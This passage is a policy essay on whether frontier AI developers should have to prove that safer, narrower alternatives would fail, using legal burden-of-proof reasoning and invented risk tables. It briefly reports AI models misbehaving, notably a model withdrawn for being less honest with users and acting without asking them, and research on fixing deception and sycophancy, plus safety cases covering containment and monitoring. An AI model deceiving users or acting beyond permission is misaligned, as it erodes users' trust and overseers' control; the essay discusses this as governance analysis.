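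The case for developing advanced AI quickly is weaker if narrower tools could deliver the same medical advances. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years without a full launch of advanced AI, perhaps thanks to more specialised systems. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for general AI, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. So a developer that relies on the daily death toll to justify speed still has to show that only its kind of AI will reduce that toll soon enough. Bostrom's calculation assumes an answer to this question of necessity.

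The surgery analogy also leaves out consent, because a heart patient takes the risk for himself, while a company that launches a superintelligence takes it for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. No single date can suit them all, and nothing in the model implies that a company should choose it.

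Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a long delay is easier to justify. Bostrom leaves that question for later work, and his introduction to the online version emphasises that the paper omits other important factors. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is a little harsh, because the paper often recommends a pause, although in some scenarios it recommends going faster than we otherwise would.

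Two points from the objection still hold. Delay leads to deaths, and anyone who proposes it should say what it would achieve. A critic who names a safer alternative should therefore say roughly how much longer it would take. The premise about irreversible harm also holds in a weaker form. Both mistakes cause irreversible deaths, but people who survive a wrongful delay can still change their minds, which is impossible after human extinction.

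### One company cannot control its rivals

A company that stops alone may only let a worse one take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applied this argument to countries when it opposed the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports that the think tank said an American ban would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

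Häggström replies that "someone else will do it" can explain why a company races without excusing it. He compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. This criticism is fair to a company that makes no attempt to escape the dilemma, but less fair to one that has tried, because stopping alone might increase the danger.

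A company can show what would probably happen if it slowed down alone and what it has done to make a joint slowdown possible, though it would be unreasonable to make it prove that no international agreement could ever work. The escaped prisoners in *Bailey* had to offer evidence that they had tried to surrender. Similarly, a company that says it would gladly slow down with others could point to an agreement it has offered them, inspections it has accepted or legislation it has supported. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators would help its case, while any lobbying against limits on both itself and its rivals would hurt it.

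Such efforts show good faith but do not show that a joint slowdown would fail. A government can often answer that question better than a company, because it can regulate the company's domestic rivals and negotiate with foreign ones, so Druzin and colleagues have good reason to address their argument to states. The prospects for agreement may also be better than the American Enterprise Institute suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that countries could come to favour a moratorium out of self-interest, and Häggström doubts that China's leaders are any keener than America's to destroy the world.

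### Regulators have a burden too

A government that makes developers prove their case is restricting them, so it must justify itself as well. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Anthropic's 2026 litigation over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk shows that a developer can also be the one demanding justification. The statute behind the designation requires the government to address less intrusive measures. Anthropic can hold the government to that requirement and still owe the public an answer about safer alternatives, because its own work creates risk.

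The two burdens need not conflict, because they concern different decisions. A legislature has to justify the permit system, and each applicant then has to justify its own project. The legislature's task may be easier where the science is unsettled. Druzin and colleagues cite World Trade Organization rulings that let a government base health protections on a respected minority view among scientists. But evidence that justifies asking developers for proof might not justify a permanent ban, and a government that wanted a ban would have to explain why a permit system was not enough.

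## How strong the proof should be

If developers must prove that a safer alternative would fail, a regulator still has to decide how sure to be before accepting the proof. A sensible threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be, and people do not make other risky decisions by asking only what is more likely than not. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares courts with doctors. A doctor who treated patients if and only if they were more than 50% likely to be ill would withhold cheap, harmless pills from people who might need them, and would operate on people who were nearly as likely to be well.

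Justice Harlan applied this idea to trials in *In re Winship* (1970). A judge had found that a 12-year-old stole $112 from a pocketbook, while admitting that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Harlan agreed, quoting Justice Brennan's argument in *Speiser* about error, and explained that the choice of standard should reflect how much harm each kind of error does to society.

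### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the loss from wrongly accepting it, and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the claim has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *pR*. It is better to accept when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*,

which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

The legal scholar John Kaplan published an equivalent formula in 1968, and Ligertwood applies it to criminal trials in *The Uncertainty of Proof*. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one-half, the ordinary civil standard.

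The threshold can also be well below one-half. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagines a drug for nausea in pregnancy that may cause birth defects. If it does, it will cause $1 billion of harm, and the relief it brings is worth $300 million either way. Wrongly condemning the drug loses the $300 million, while wrongly clearing it loses $700 million, the harm minus the relief. A court should therefore condemn the drug once it is more than 30% likely to be harmful. If the relief were worth more than $1 billion, the court should clear the drug even if everyone knew it caused birth defects.

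Kaplow thinks this kind of calculation suits permits better than lawsuits about past conduct, because the standard of proof in a lawsuit also affects how people behave beforehand. With a permit, an official only decides whether somebody may go ahead. A driving examiner, for instance, should be surer about someone who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary motorist. A decision about whether a company may train a frontier model would be of the same kind.

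### A fast path and a slower one

Suppose a company wants to build general AI quickly, and critics propose a slower programme that relies on narrow medical tools. The figures below are invented. Each total adds the risk of a catastrophe from AI to the risk from other dangers, such as pandemics. (Adding slightly overstates the total, because both catastrophes could happen, but the error is negligible for risks this small.)

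| Course | Risk from AI | Risk from other dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer alternative, if it works | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Safer alternative, if it fails | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Fast path | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The company claims that the alternative would fail. If the regulator wrongly accepts this claim, the world faces a risk of 2.5% instead of 2.0%, so *A* is 0.5 percentage points. If the regulator wrongly rejects it, the risk is 3.5% instead of 2.5%, so *R* is 1 percentage point. The threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third.

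Suppose the regulator thinks the alternative is 40% likely to fail. The alternative's expected total risk is then 2.6%, slightly more than the fast path's, so the formula favours the company. The regulator would grant permission based on a claim it thinks is probably false.

The company must prove more if the fast path is more dangerous. If its AI risk is 2.25%, its total is 3.25%, *A* rises to 1.25 points and *R* falls to 0.25. The company must then show that the alternative is more than about 83% likely to fail. If the AI risk is 2.75%, the total is 3.75%, which is worse than the alternative even when the alternative fails. No proof about the alternative can help the company then, and it would have to make its own plan safer.

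A threshold of one-third also weakens the burden of persuasion. Requiring the company to show that failure is more than one-third likely has the same effect as requiring the critics to show that success is at least two-thirds likely. The critics would therefore have the harder task, even though the company would formally bear the burden.

### High stakes on both sides

The severity of a catastrophe does not by itself justify holding developers to a very high standard of proof. The standard depends on the ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes. Kaplow points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change which side is greater. If every total in the table were ten times larger, the threshold would still be one-third. With the table's figures, wrongly blocking the fast path is the worse mistake.

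So the stakes alone do not always justify a heavy burden of proof on the developer. The case for one also rests on consent, control of the evidence and self-interest.

Consent is a reason to give more weight to the danger that the company itself creates. If each point of AI risk counts as one and a half, the threshold in the first example rises from one-third to two-thirds. If each point counts double, the fast path scores the same as a failed alternative, so even certain proof of failure would show only that the two are equal. A modest change in a moral judgment can therefore decide the case, and the formula does not determine which weight is right.

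Who controls the evidence mainly affects *p*. If the company has tested narrower tools and refuses to release the results, the regulator can reasonably suspect that the tools worked well. But a low threshold gives the company little reason to release anything, since a regulator who starts at 40% will approve the project without any evidence from the company. Kaplow notes that the threshold influences how much evidence the parties produce. This is a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula does, at least for a party that could easily find out more.

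Self-interest matters because the company may supply the numbers. Suppose the fast path's true total risk is 3.0%, but the company reports 2.5%. The regulator will then set the threshold at one-third when it should be two-thirds. An honest but optimistic company could easily be off by half a percentage point. The regulator should therefore get its own estimate of the fast path's risk before deciding how much proof to demand about the alternative.

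### Where the numbers would come from

Independent estimates are far too imprecise to settle a difference of half a point. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if organisations carried on as usual, with a 95% confidence interval for that average of 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers caution that such figures summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events happen.

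The survey also shows the limits of adding risks together. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Those chances add up to more than 120%, which is impossible for a probability. The total is too high because several catastrophes could happen together and because the categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to two of them. The sums in the invented example work only because the risks are small and separate.

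Page suggests that a decision-maker who is unsure of a probability should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the fast path's AI risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 6%. The weighted average is 1.5%, the figure in the table. If the regulator used only the more likely value, 1%, the fast path's total would be 2.0%, the same as the alternative's at its best, and the company would need almost no proof. Page warns that asking what is "more likely than not" can be too lax in this way when a danger is unlikely but severe.

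The decision also depends on how likely the regulator thought failure was before seeing the evidence. Suppose a pilot study of the narrow tools produces results that are twice as likely if the alternative would fail as if it would work. A regulator who began by thinking failure 50% likely should now put it at 67%, and one who began at 10% should put it at 18%. If the threshold is one-third, the first regulator approves the fast path and the second refuses it. Doctors can base their starting estimate on how common a disease is, but nobody has a comparable record of how often slower AI programmes succeeded or failed.

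Calculations for one project can also mislead when several companies apply. A second company's fast path would add its own AI risk, while the first might already have provided much of the protection against pandemics. A regulator should therefore compare the second project with a world that already contains the first. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes on Kaplan's article, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, raise the general problem that a rule applied many times affects the whole system.

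Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, concluded that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in legal proof, and that using it conflicted with other important values. A regulator who announced a threshold of 33.3% based on inputs this poor would deserve his criticism. The formula is more useful for checking arguments. For instance, it shows that an enormous danger does not by itself set the standard of proof, and that a company has to say how dangerous its own plan is before anyone can judge how much proof to require. Someone who rejects the numbers still has to compare the two mistakes in some other way.

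### Mistakes that people can undo

Courts sometimes ask for more proof when a mistake would be permanent. In *Santosky v. Kramer*, the Supreme Court held that New York could not end parents' rights to their child on a mere preponderance of the evidence, partly because the parents' loss would be irrevocable.

The same concern applies to the invented example, because the table leaves out the possibility that people notice after a few years that the safer alternative has failed and switch to the fast path. If switching would bring the total risk down from 3.5% to 3.0%, wrongly rejecting the company's claim adds only half a percentage point of risk, and the threshold rises from one-third to one-half. If the fast path fails, there may be no chance to switch. The company could answer that a careless rival might take the lead before people switch to the fast path, so switching would achieve less.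 If it can show this, the threshold should move back towards one-third.

The regulator can also wait for better evidence. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, observes that the value of a further medical test depends on what the doctor would do with the result. Suppose again that the alternative is 40% likely to fail and the fast path leaves a risk of 2.5%. A regulator who decides today chooses the fast path. Suppose also that a one-year trial of the narrow tools would show for certain whether the alternative works. There is a 60% chance that it works and the regulator can choose a risk of 2.0%, and a 40% chance that it fails and the regulator falls back on 2.5%. The expected risk is 2.2%, so the trial is worth running if the year's delay adds less than 0.3 percentage points.

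The trial is most valuable when the probability of failure is close to the threshold, because the regulator is most likely to choose wrongly there. If failure is already 95% likely, the trial saves only 0.025 points. If the fast path is worse than even a failed alternative, the trial is worth nothing for this decision, since no result would make the regulator choose the fast path. A real trial would also be less conclusive than the one assumed here, as was the year of blocking on request in *Playboy*. Still, when an application is near the threshold, the regulator will often be right to answer "not yet", set a date, and describe the evidence that would settle the matter.

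### Rights and a moving threshold

People who think in terms of rights may object to the whole method because it lowers the required proof whenever breaking the rule would be useful enough. Ligertwood describes an unemployed man with a criminal record and no family to support who is charged with one of a series of burglaries. A jury that followed the formula might convict him on slight evidence, reasoning that acquitting the real burglar would be disastrous while convicting this man would do little harm. The law does not let a jury convict on those grounds, even if doing so might prevent many burglaries.

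According to the MIT notes, "utility" in Kaplan's formula is a broad term that does not assume utilitarianism. A jury could count convicting an innocent man as an enormous loss, whatever his circumstances. But the jury would still have to put a number on the wrong and compare it with other people's losses, and many defenders of rights refuse to do either.

They find it easier to accept a standard that rises with the stakes. In a 1938 Australian divorce case, *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, Justice Dixon said that the gravity of the consequences affects whether a court should find an allegation such as adultery proved. *Santosky* also raised the standard to protect people who had much to lose. On this view, a regulator could demand five-sixths from a company with a very dangerous plan but could never accept one-third. The regulator might set a minimum of one-half for anyone who exposes others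 to a grave danger without their consent.

That minimum can force the regulator to choose the riskier option. If the alternative is 45% likely to fail, its expected total risk is about 2.7%, but the regulator would still have to prefer it to a fast path at 2.5%. The extra people who die in pandemics do not consent to their deaths either. A defender of the minimum can reply that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, a common moral view that the formula does not account for.

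The burglary case also differs from the AI case because the accused man suffers so that other people can be safer, while someone whom the fast path exposes to AI risk may also gain protection from pandemics. If each person's total risk goes down, even a strong believer in rights might accept a threshold below one-half, because everyone would have reason to agree to the fast path. This argument is much weaker if the benefits go mainly to countries that can afford the new medicines, while the danger from AI falls on everyone.

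## What evidence could show that safer paths would fail

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their reasons included new treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. Suppose OpenAI or a rival asked a regulator for permission to train a larger general model because the world needs it to prevent pandemics, and critics replied that narrow vaccine tools, better ventilation and stockpiled masks would prevent them with less danger. Whatever threshold of proof the regulator had chosen, it would first have to tell the company what evidence to submit.

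### What the company would submit

The legal cases suggest six items:

1. A goal that does not mention AI. "Halve the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people in the next 20 years" would qualify, but "build a model that can design any vaccine" would not. In the eagle-feather case, a narrow definition of the goal left the challenger with almost no alternatives.
2. A list of named alternatives, including those that critics propose. Firms that apply to use dangerous chemicals in the EU already write such a list, and outsiders can add to it.
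3. A like-for-like comparison between the company's plan and each alternative. In *Ashcroft*, the government could not win by listing the flaws of internet filters, because its own law had flaws too.
4. A record of what the company has tried. Massachusetts lost its abortion-clinic case partly because it could not name one recent prosecution under the milder laws it called inadequate.
5. A review by people who do not work for the company. The EU's chemicals agency gives each application to two expert committees and invites comments from the public.
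6. A date on which the permission ends unless the company makes its case again. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft*, the findings about filters were five years old.

The goal can be too broad as well as too narrow. If it is only to "improve public health", critics could defeat the application by proposing a handwashing campaign as a safer alternative. The goal therefore needs a numerical target and a deadline, which the regulator should set itself after hearing both sides.

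The company has the most discretion in choosing the comparison. Suppose it plans to spend $20 billion over five years, and compares its future model with a vaccine tool that a university built for $30 million. The tool will probably do worse, mainly because it had so little funding. It would be fairer to compare the model with what narrow tools, masks and vaccine factories could achieve with $20 billion. The company might object that investors will pay for a model they can sell, but nobody is offering $20 billion for masks. That objection is reasonable if no government would fund the alternative either. The company should therefore present two comparisons, one with equal funding and one with the funding each option could realistically attract. If the alternative succeeds only with equal funding, the obstacle is money, which a government may be able to provide.

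In his November essay, Amodei gave a good reason for making such comparisons. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends heavily on how people build AI, so it is a mistake to treat that chance as fixed. If he is right, a company that compares its plan only with building nothing leaves out most of the choices that matter.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is close to the kind of comparison needed, because the same experts judged two futures over the same five years, using the same definition of catastrophe. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%. But neither future was a slower or narrower AI programme, and the experts rated only harms from AI, so their answers cannot show what the world would gain or lose by choosing such a programme.

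### Evidence for each argument

The four arguments that developers make need different evidence:

| Argument | Safer alternatives | What would support the necessity claim | What would defeat it | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dangers | Non-AI measures, narrow tools, AI that answers questions without acting | With equal money, the alternatives get stuck at a step that a general model can handle | The alternatives reach the goal, or no AI can speed up the slow steps | Narrow tools that help with single steps, such as AlphaFold |
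| Safety research | Research on small or existing models | New models fail in ways that researchers could not have predicted from older ones | Researchers predict and fix most of the failures by studying older models | A study of fixes for known failures, and a report of unexpected failures in a new model |
| Less careful rivals | Joint limits, or staying slightly behind the leader | Rivals speed up when one company slows down, and refuse limits that inspectors could check | Rivals slow down too, or total risk falls even if they do not | Short pauses at two companies, and proposals for joint limits |
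| Defence | Access for vetted defenders only, older models, ordinary security work | Defenders who rely on these fall to attacks that a newer model would have stopped | Defenders do about as well without the newer model | Restricted releases, which show that a company can limit access |

### Vaccines, masks and machines that only answer questions

The argument about disease depends on which steps are slow. Suppose a new vaccine takes 2 months to design, 10 months to test on volunteers and 6 months to manufacture. A narrow tool might cut the design time to two weeks and leave the other 16 months unchanged. A company that says only general AI can shorten those months should explain how. If the trial takes 10 months because doctors must wait to see who falls ill, a more capable model may not help much, and an extra factory might save more time. If half of the 10 months goes on planning and paperwork,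 a general model could help a lot, but an existing one might too.

Masks and ventilation can slow an airborne disease before anyone has designed a vaccine. A company could ignore these measures if it defined its goal as "faster vaccines", but if its goal were to save lives, it would have to show that relying on them would leave too many deaths, perhaps because people stop wearing masks after a few weeks. Researchers could test part of that claim in offices and schools for far less than the price of a frontier model.

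Another alternative is AI that does not act. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with estimated probabilities but have no goals of its own. They hoped it could speed up research without the danger of an AI pursuing the wrong goals. A sceptic can reply that much useful work consists of acting, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. People could also turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding the answers to a robot.

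A company could test the alternative on a small scale by training an agent and a question-answering system at similar cost and giving both the same laboratory problems. Human scientists would carry out the question-answering system's suggestions. If the agent solves a problem in two weeks and the other system takes three, few people would call the agent necessary. If the other system takes two years, the company has a much stronger case, though it would still have to show that the result holds for larger systems.

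In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit. But narrow vaccine tools and better masks are also new technologies, so that record doesn't show that these safer alternatives would fail.

### Small models as test subjects

The claim that safety research needs frontier models is easier to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), a team from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether AI agents could do some of the research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent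 read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It repeated this until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original ones, which had only about two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were still small compared with a frontier system. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

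Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

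A developer could reasonably cite this study as evidence that safety research benefits from capable AI researchers, and a critic could reasonably cite it as evidence that small models are useful test subjects. But Opus 4.8 already existed, so its success is no reason to build a more capable model. The team also did not try the same research with much older models in place of Opus 4.8, which would have shown how much capability the work requires.

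Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to the next model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests an existing model can help make a slightly stronger one safer. The result would be much more informative if the gap in capability between the two models were larger and the audit had covered failures other than the ten Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

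All ten failures were already well known and had tests. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no tests, and that some may appear only when an agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which employees making limited use of a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

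This is good evidence for the developers' side, since nobody had found the failures without using the model, but it does not show that nobody could have. OpenAI could run the new tests on its older models and publish the results. If the older models fail the same way on long tasks, researchers could have found the problem without the new model.

Chen and colleagues suggest a research project that would also make a good test of necessity. They would train a forecaster to predict the failures of each generation of models, using only information that was available about the generation before. Human researchers could try the same thing. Before a company trained its next model, outsiders would spend six months with its current one and write down the failures they expected. Suppose the next model turns out to have 20 serious failures. If the outsiders had listed 18 of them and had fixes ready for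 most, the current model would have taught them nearly everything they needed. If they had listed only 3, the company's claim would look strong. (Somebody would also have to count the false alarms, or the outsiders could succeed by listing everything.)

The company's own experiments belong in the record as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company wanted to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller-scale training and evaluations first. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* dates the end of the hold to August 28. OpenAI evidently thought it could learn something about the large run from smaller ones. If it had been applying for permission, it would have had to report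 what it found in those runs and which questions it could answer only by doing the large one.

### What rivals do when one company slows down

Developers have predicted what would happen if they slowed down, and in late 2026 two of them briefly did. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest with users than its predecessor and more willing to act without asking them. In thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could now hold back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or somebody else caught up. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

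This is limited evidence, because Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment and did not describe it as a response to OpenAI's pause. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, cites a report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not seem to regard six weeks as a disaster. But many things can move a share price in one day, and a company that is ahead risks less by pausing than one that is behind. OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it gave that as a reason for common standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

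Companies could make future pauses much more informative by writing down beforehand what they expect to lose. Suppose a company predicts that during a two-month pause it will lose 10% of its customers and a less careful rival will take the lead. If it loses 1% of its customers and keeps its lead, it should not be able to use the same prediction in its next application. If the rival does overtake it and then cuts its own safety testing, the argument for staying ahead becomes considerably stronger.

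A joint limit is the alternative that most needs testing, but its terms are still vague. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* describes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki suggests that companies agree on thresholds and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. A model might also learn dangerous skills in later training without getting better at predicting text, which is presumably one reason OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. Critics can already propose a joint limit as an alternative, but nobody can say how much risk it would remove until the companies choose a number.

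Critics' evidence has similar gaps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, followed at some point by a worldwide halt. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high under light regulation or an American race to dominate AI. These ratings rest on their own analysis, so a regulator should treat them as cautiously as a company's figures about its own model.

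Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement, incomplete as a strategy and slow to deliver AI's benefits, and they think it could last for decades. Their agenda lists about 400 open research questions, such as how governments could detect secret training. Critics shouldn't have to answer all 400 before a halt counts as an alternative, but a developer can reasonably ask for the answers on which the plan depends. For example, if nobody can detect a secret training run, a halt might stop everyone except those who cheat.

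### Defenders with and without the newest model

Restricted access is the obvious alternative to giving everyone a model that is good at finding software flaws. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House official, reports that the US government withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears. It adds that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities.

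These cases show that companies can restrict access, at least for a while. They do not show whether the defenders who received the tools were better protected, or whether everyone else was worse off. Restricting access is an alternative to releasing a model widely, not to building it, and the model could still do harm during a test, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

A trial could separate these questions. Suppose 300 hospitals want help with security. Researchers randomly give 100 of them the newest model, 100 an older model, and 100 equivalent funding for ordinary security work. Six months later, outside testers try to break into all 300, using the newest model because real attackers may soon have something like it. If the testers get into 10 hospitals in the first group, 12 in the second and 40 in the third, AI helps a great deal, but the newest model adds very little beyond the older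 one. If they get into 10, 38 and 40, the company has good evidence for its claim. The testers would need the hospitals' consent and a way to avoid disrupting patient care.

Even the second result would support only software defence. Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up in every field, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to stop. If they are right, ordinary defences may fail against such weapons, but so may the capable AI that developers hope will be enough in the right hands. A company that relies on defence should therefore name the attack it has in mind and provide evidence about it.

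### What current rules and proposals ask for

The closest existing document is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

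According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it, but not deployment. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press, describes a review in which a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team running the training has to answer. Senior leaders then read the case, and each of them can veto the run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

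Winter and Bullock describe the California and New York laws as transparency laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. They say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar transparency and reporting requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to cover both the California law and the EU's AI Act, sets out how the company assesses and reduces risks from the models those laws cover. As described, none of these requires a developer to show that a safer course would fail to reach the same goal.

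Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would go further in other ways. As Gupta and Common Dreams describe them, a company would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. The company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. These rules would slow or stop a dangerous project, but they too concern the project's own safety and pace.

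A safety case can succeed even if nobody mentions a narrower design that would do the same work with less risk.

OpenAI's process could close part of the gap with little extra work. Whoever writes the dissenting report could name the best alternative to the planned run, such as a smaller run or a three-month delay, and the training team could explain why it would not be good enough. The team will often have discussed this already. Writing it down would give outsiders something to check and discourage the company from inventing the reasons afterwards.

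### Who could judge the evidence

A colleague who writes a dissenting report knows the technology and can see the evidence early, but both the colleague and the senior leaders work for a company that wants the model. The leaders' vetoes protect against a single careless executive, though they help less if all the leaders are overconfident in the same way. OpenAI's guidelines would also give auditors enough access to verify a safety case. That improves on the early safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

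Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. It could compare applications from several companies, and it would notice if one company called an alternative impossible while another was using it. The Supreme Court made the same kind of comparison when it ruled against Arkansas over prisoners' beards. However, the three companies share an interest in finding that the world needs frontier AI, so the body would be better at judging which frontier project is safer than whether narrower tools could replace them all.

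A government agency would have more legitimacy, but it may lack the skills. *What Should Be Done* criticizes the US government for restricting models without knowing what a company would have to do to satisfy it. It says that senior officials fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, within days of his appointment. Much of the center's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. The paper's author has ties to the industry, as suggested by his note that he was not speaking for OpenAI, but the complaint would be serious whoever made it. An agency in that condition might refuse everything or approve everything because it cannot tell a good application from a bad one.

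Winter and Bullock oppose a rule under which companies could build only systems they had already proved safe. They would probably also object to a demanding test of necessity, since they think strict rules for a poorly understood technology often fail and are hard to undo. But they want governments to spend heavily on expert staff, secure testing and access to information, and they warn that this takes years. Any agency judging claims of necessity would need the same things, so people who disagree about the burden of proof could still agree on hiring the experts now.

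The best arrangement is probably to separate those who assess the evidence from those who decide, as the EU does with chemicals. A technical panel would report how likely each alternative is to fail. It should include biologists and public-health experts, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of masks or vaccine trials. A public authority would then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Saeri and colleagues give another reason to keep that decision away from developers. Their experts thought developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to them.

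Critics would also need money. A company that spends billions on its plan can easily commission a study of why the alternatives are inadequate, while a small group that favours better ventilation may not be able to pay for one trial. The regulator could charge applicants a fee and use it to test the most promising alternative. If the panel has to see trade secrets or dangerous technical details, it can examine them in private, then publish its conclusions and enough of its reasoning for others to criticise.

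### What no study can settle yet

Some questions will stay open however good the panel is. Nobody can measure how an unbuilt model will behave, and a forecaster that has been right about three generations of models could be wrong about the fourth. The chance that China's government would accept inspections depends partly on who is in power and what they are offered. Comparing two 20-year research programmes would take 20 years, which is too long to inform the choice between them. On such questions, the company can offer at most a reasoned prediction, and the regulator has to decide based on who bears the burden of proof.

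A renewal date helps with some of them. After two years, the regulator could check whether the narrow tools had reached their targets, whether the rivals had accepted any limits, and whether the new model had failed in the ways outsiders expected. It could also check the company's predictions and, if they had been wrong, give less weight to its next ones.

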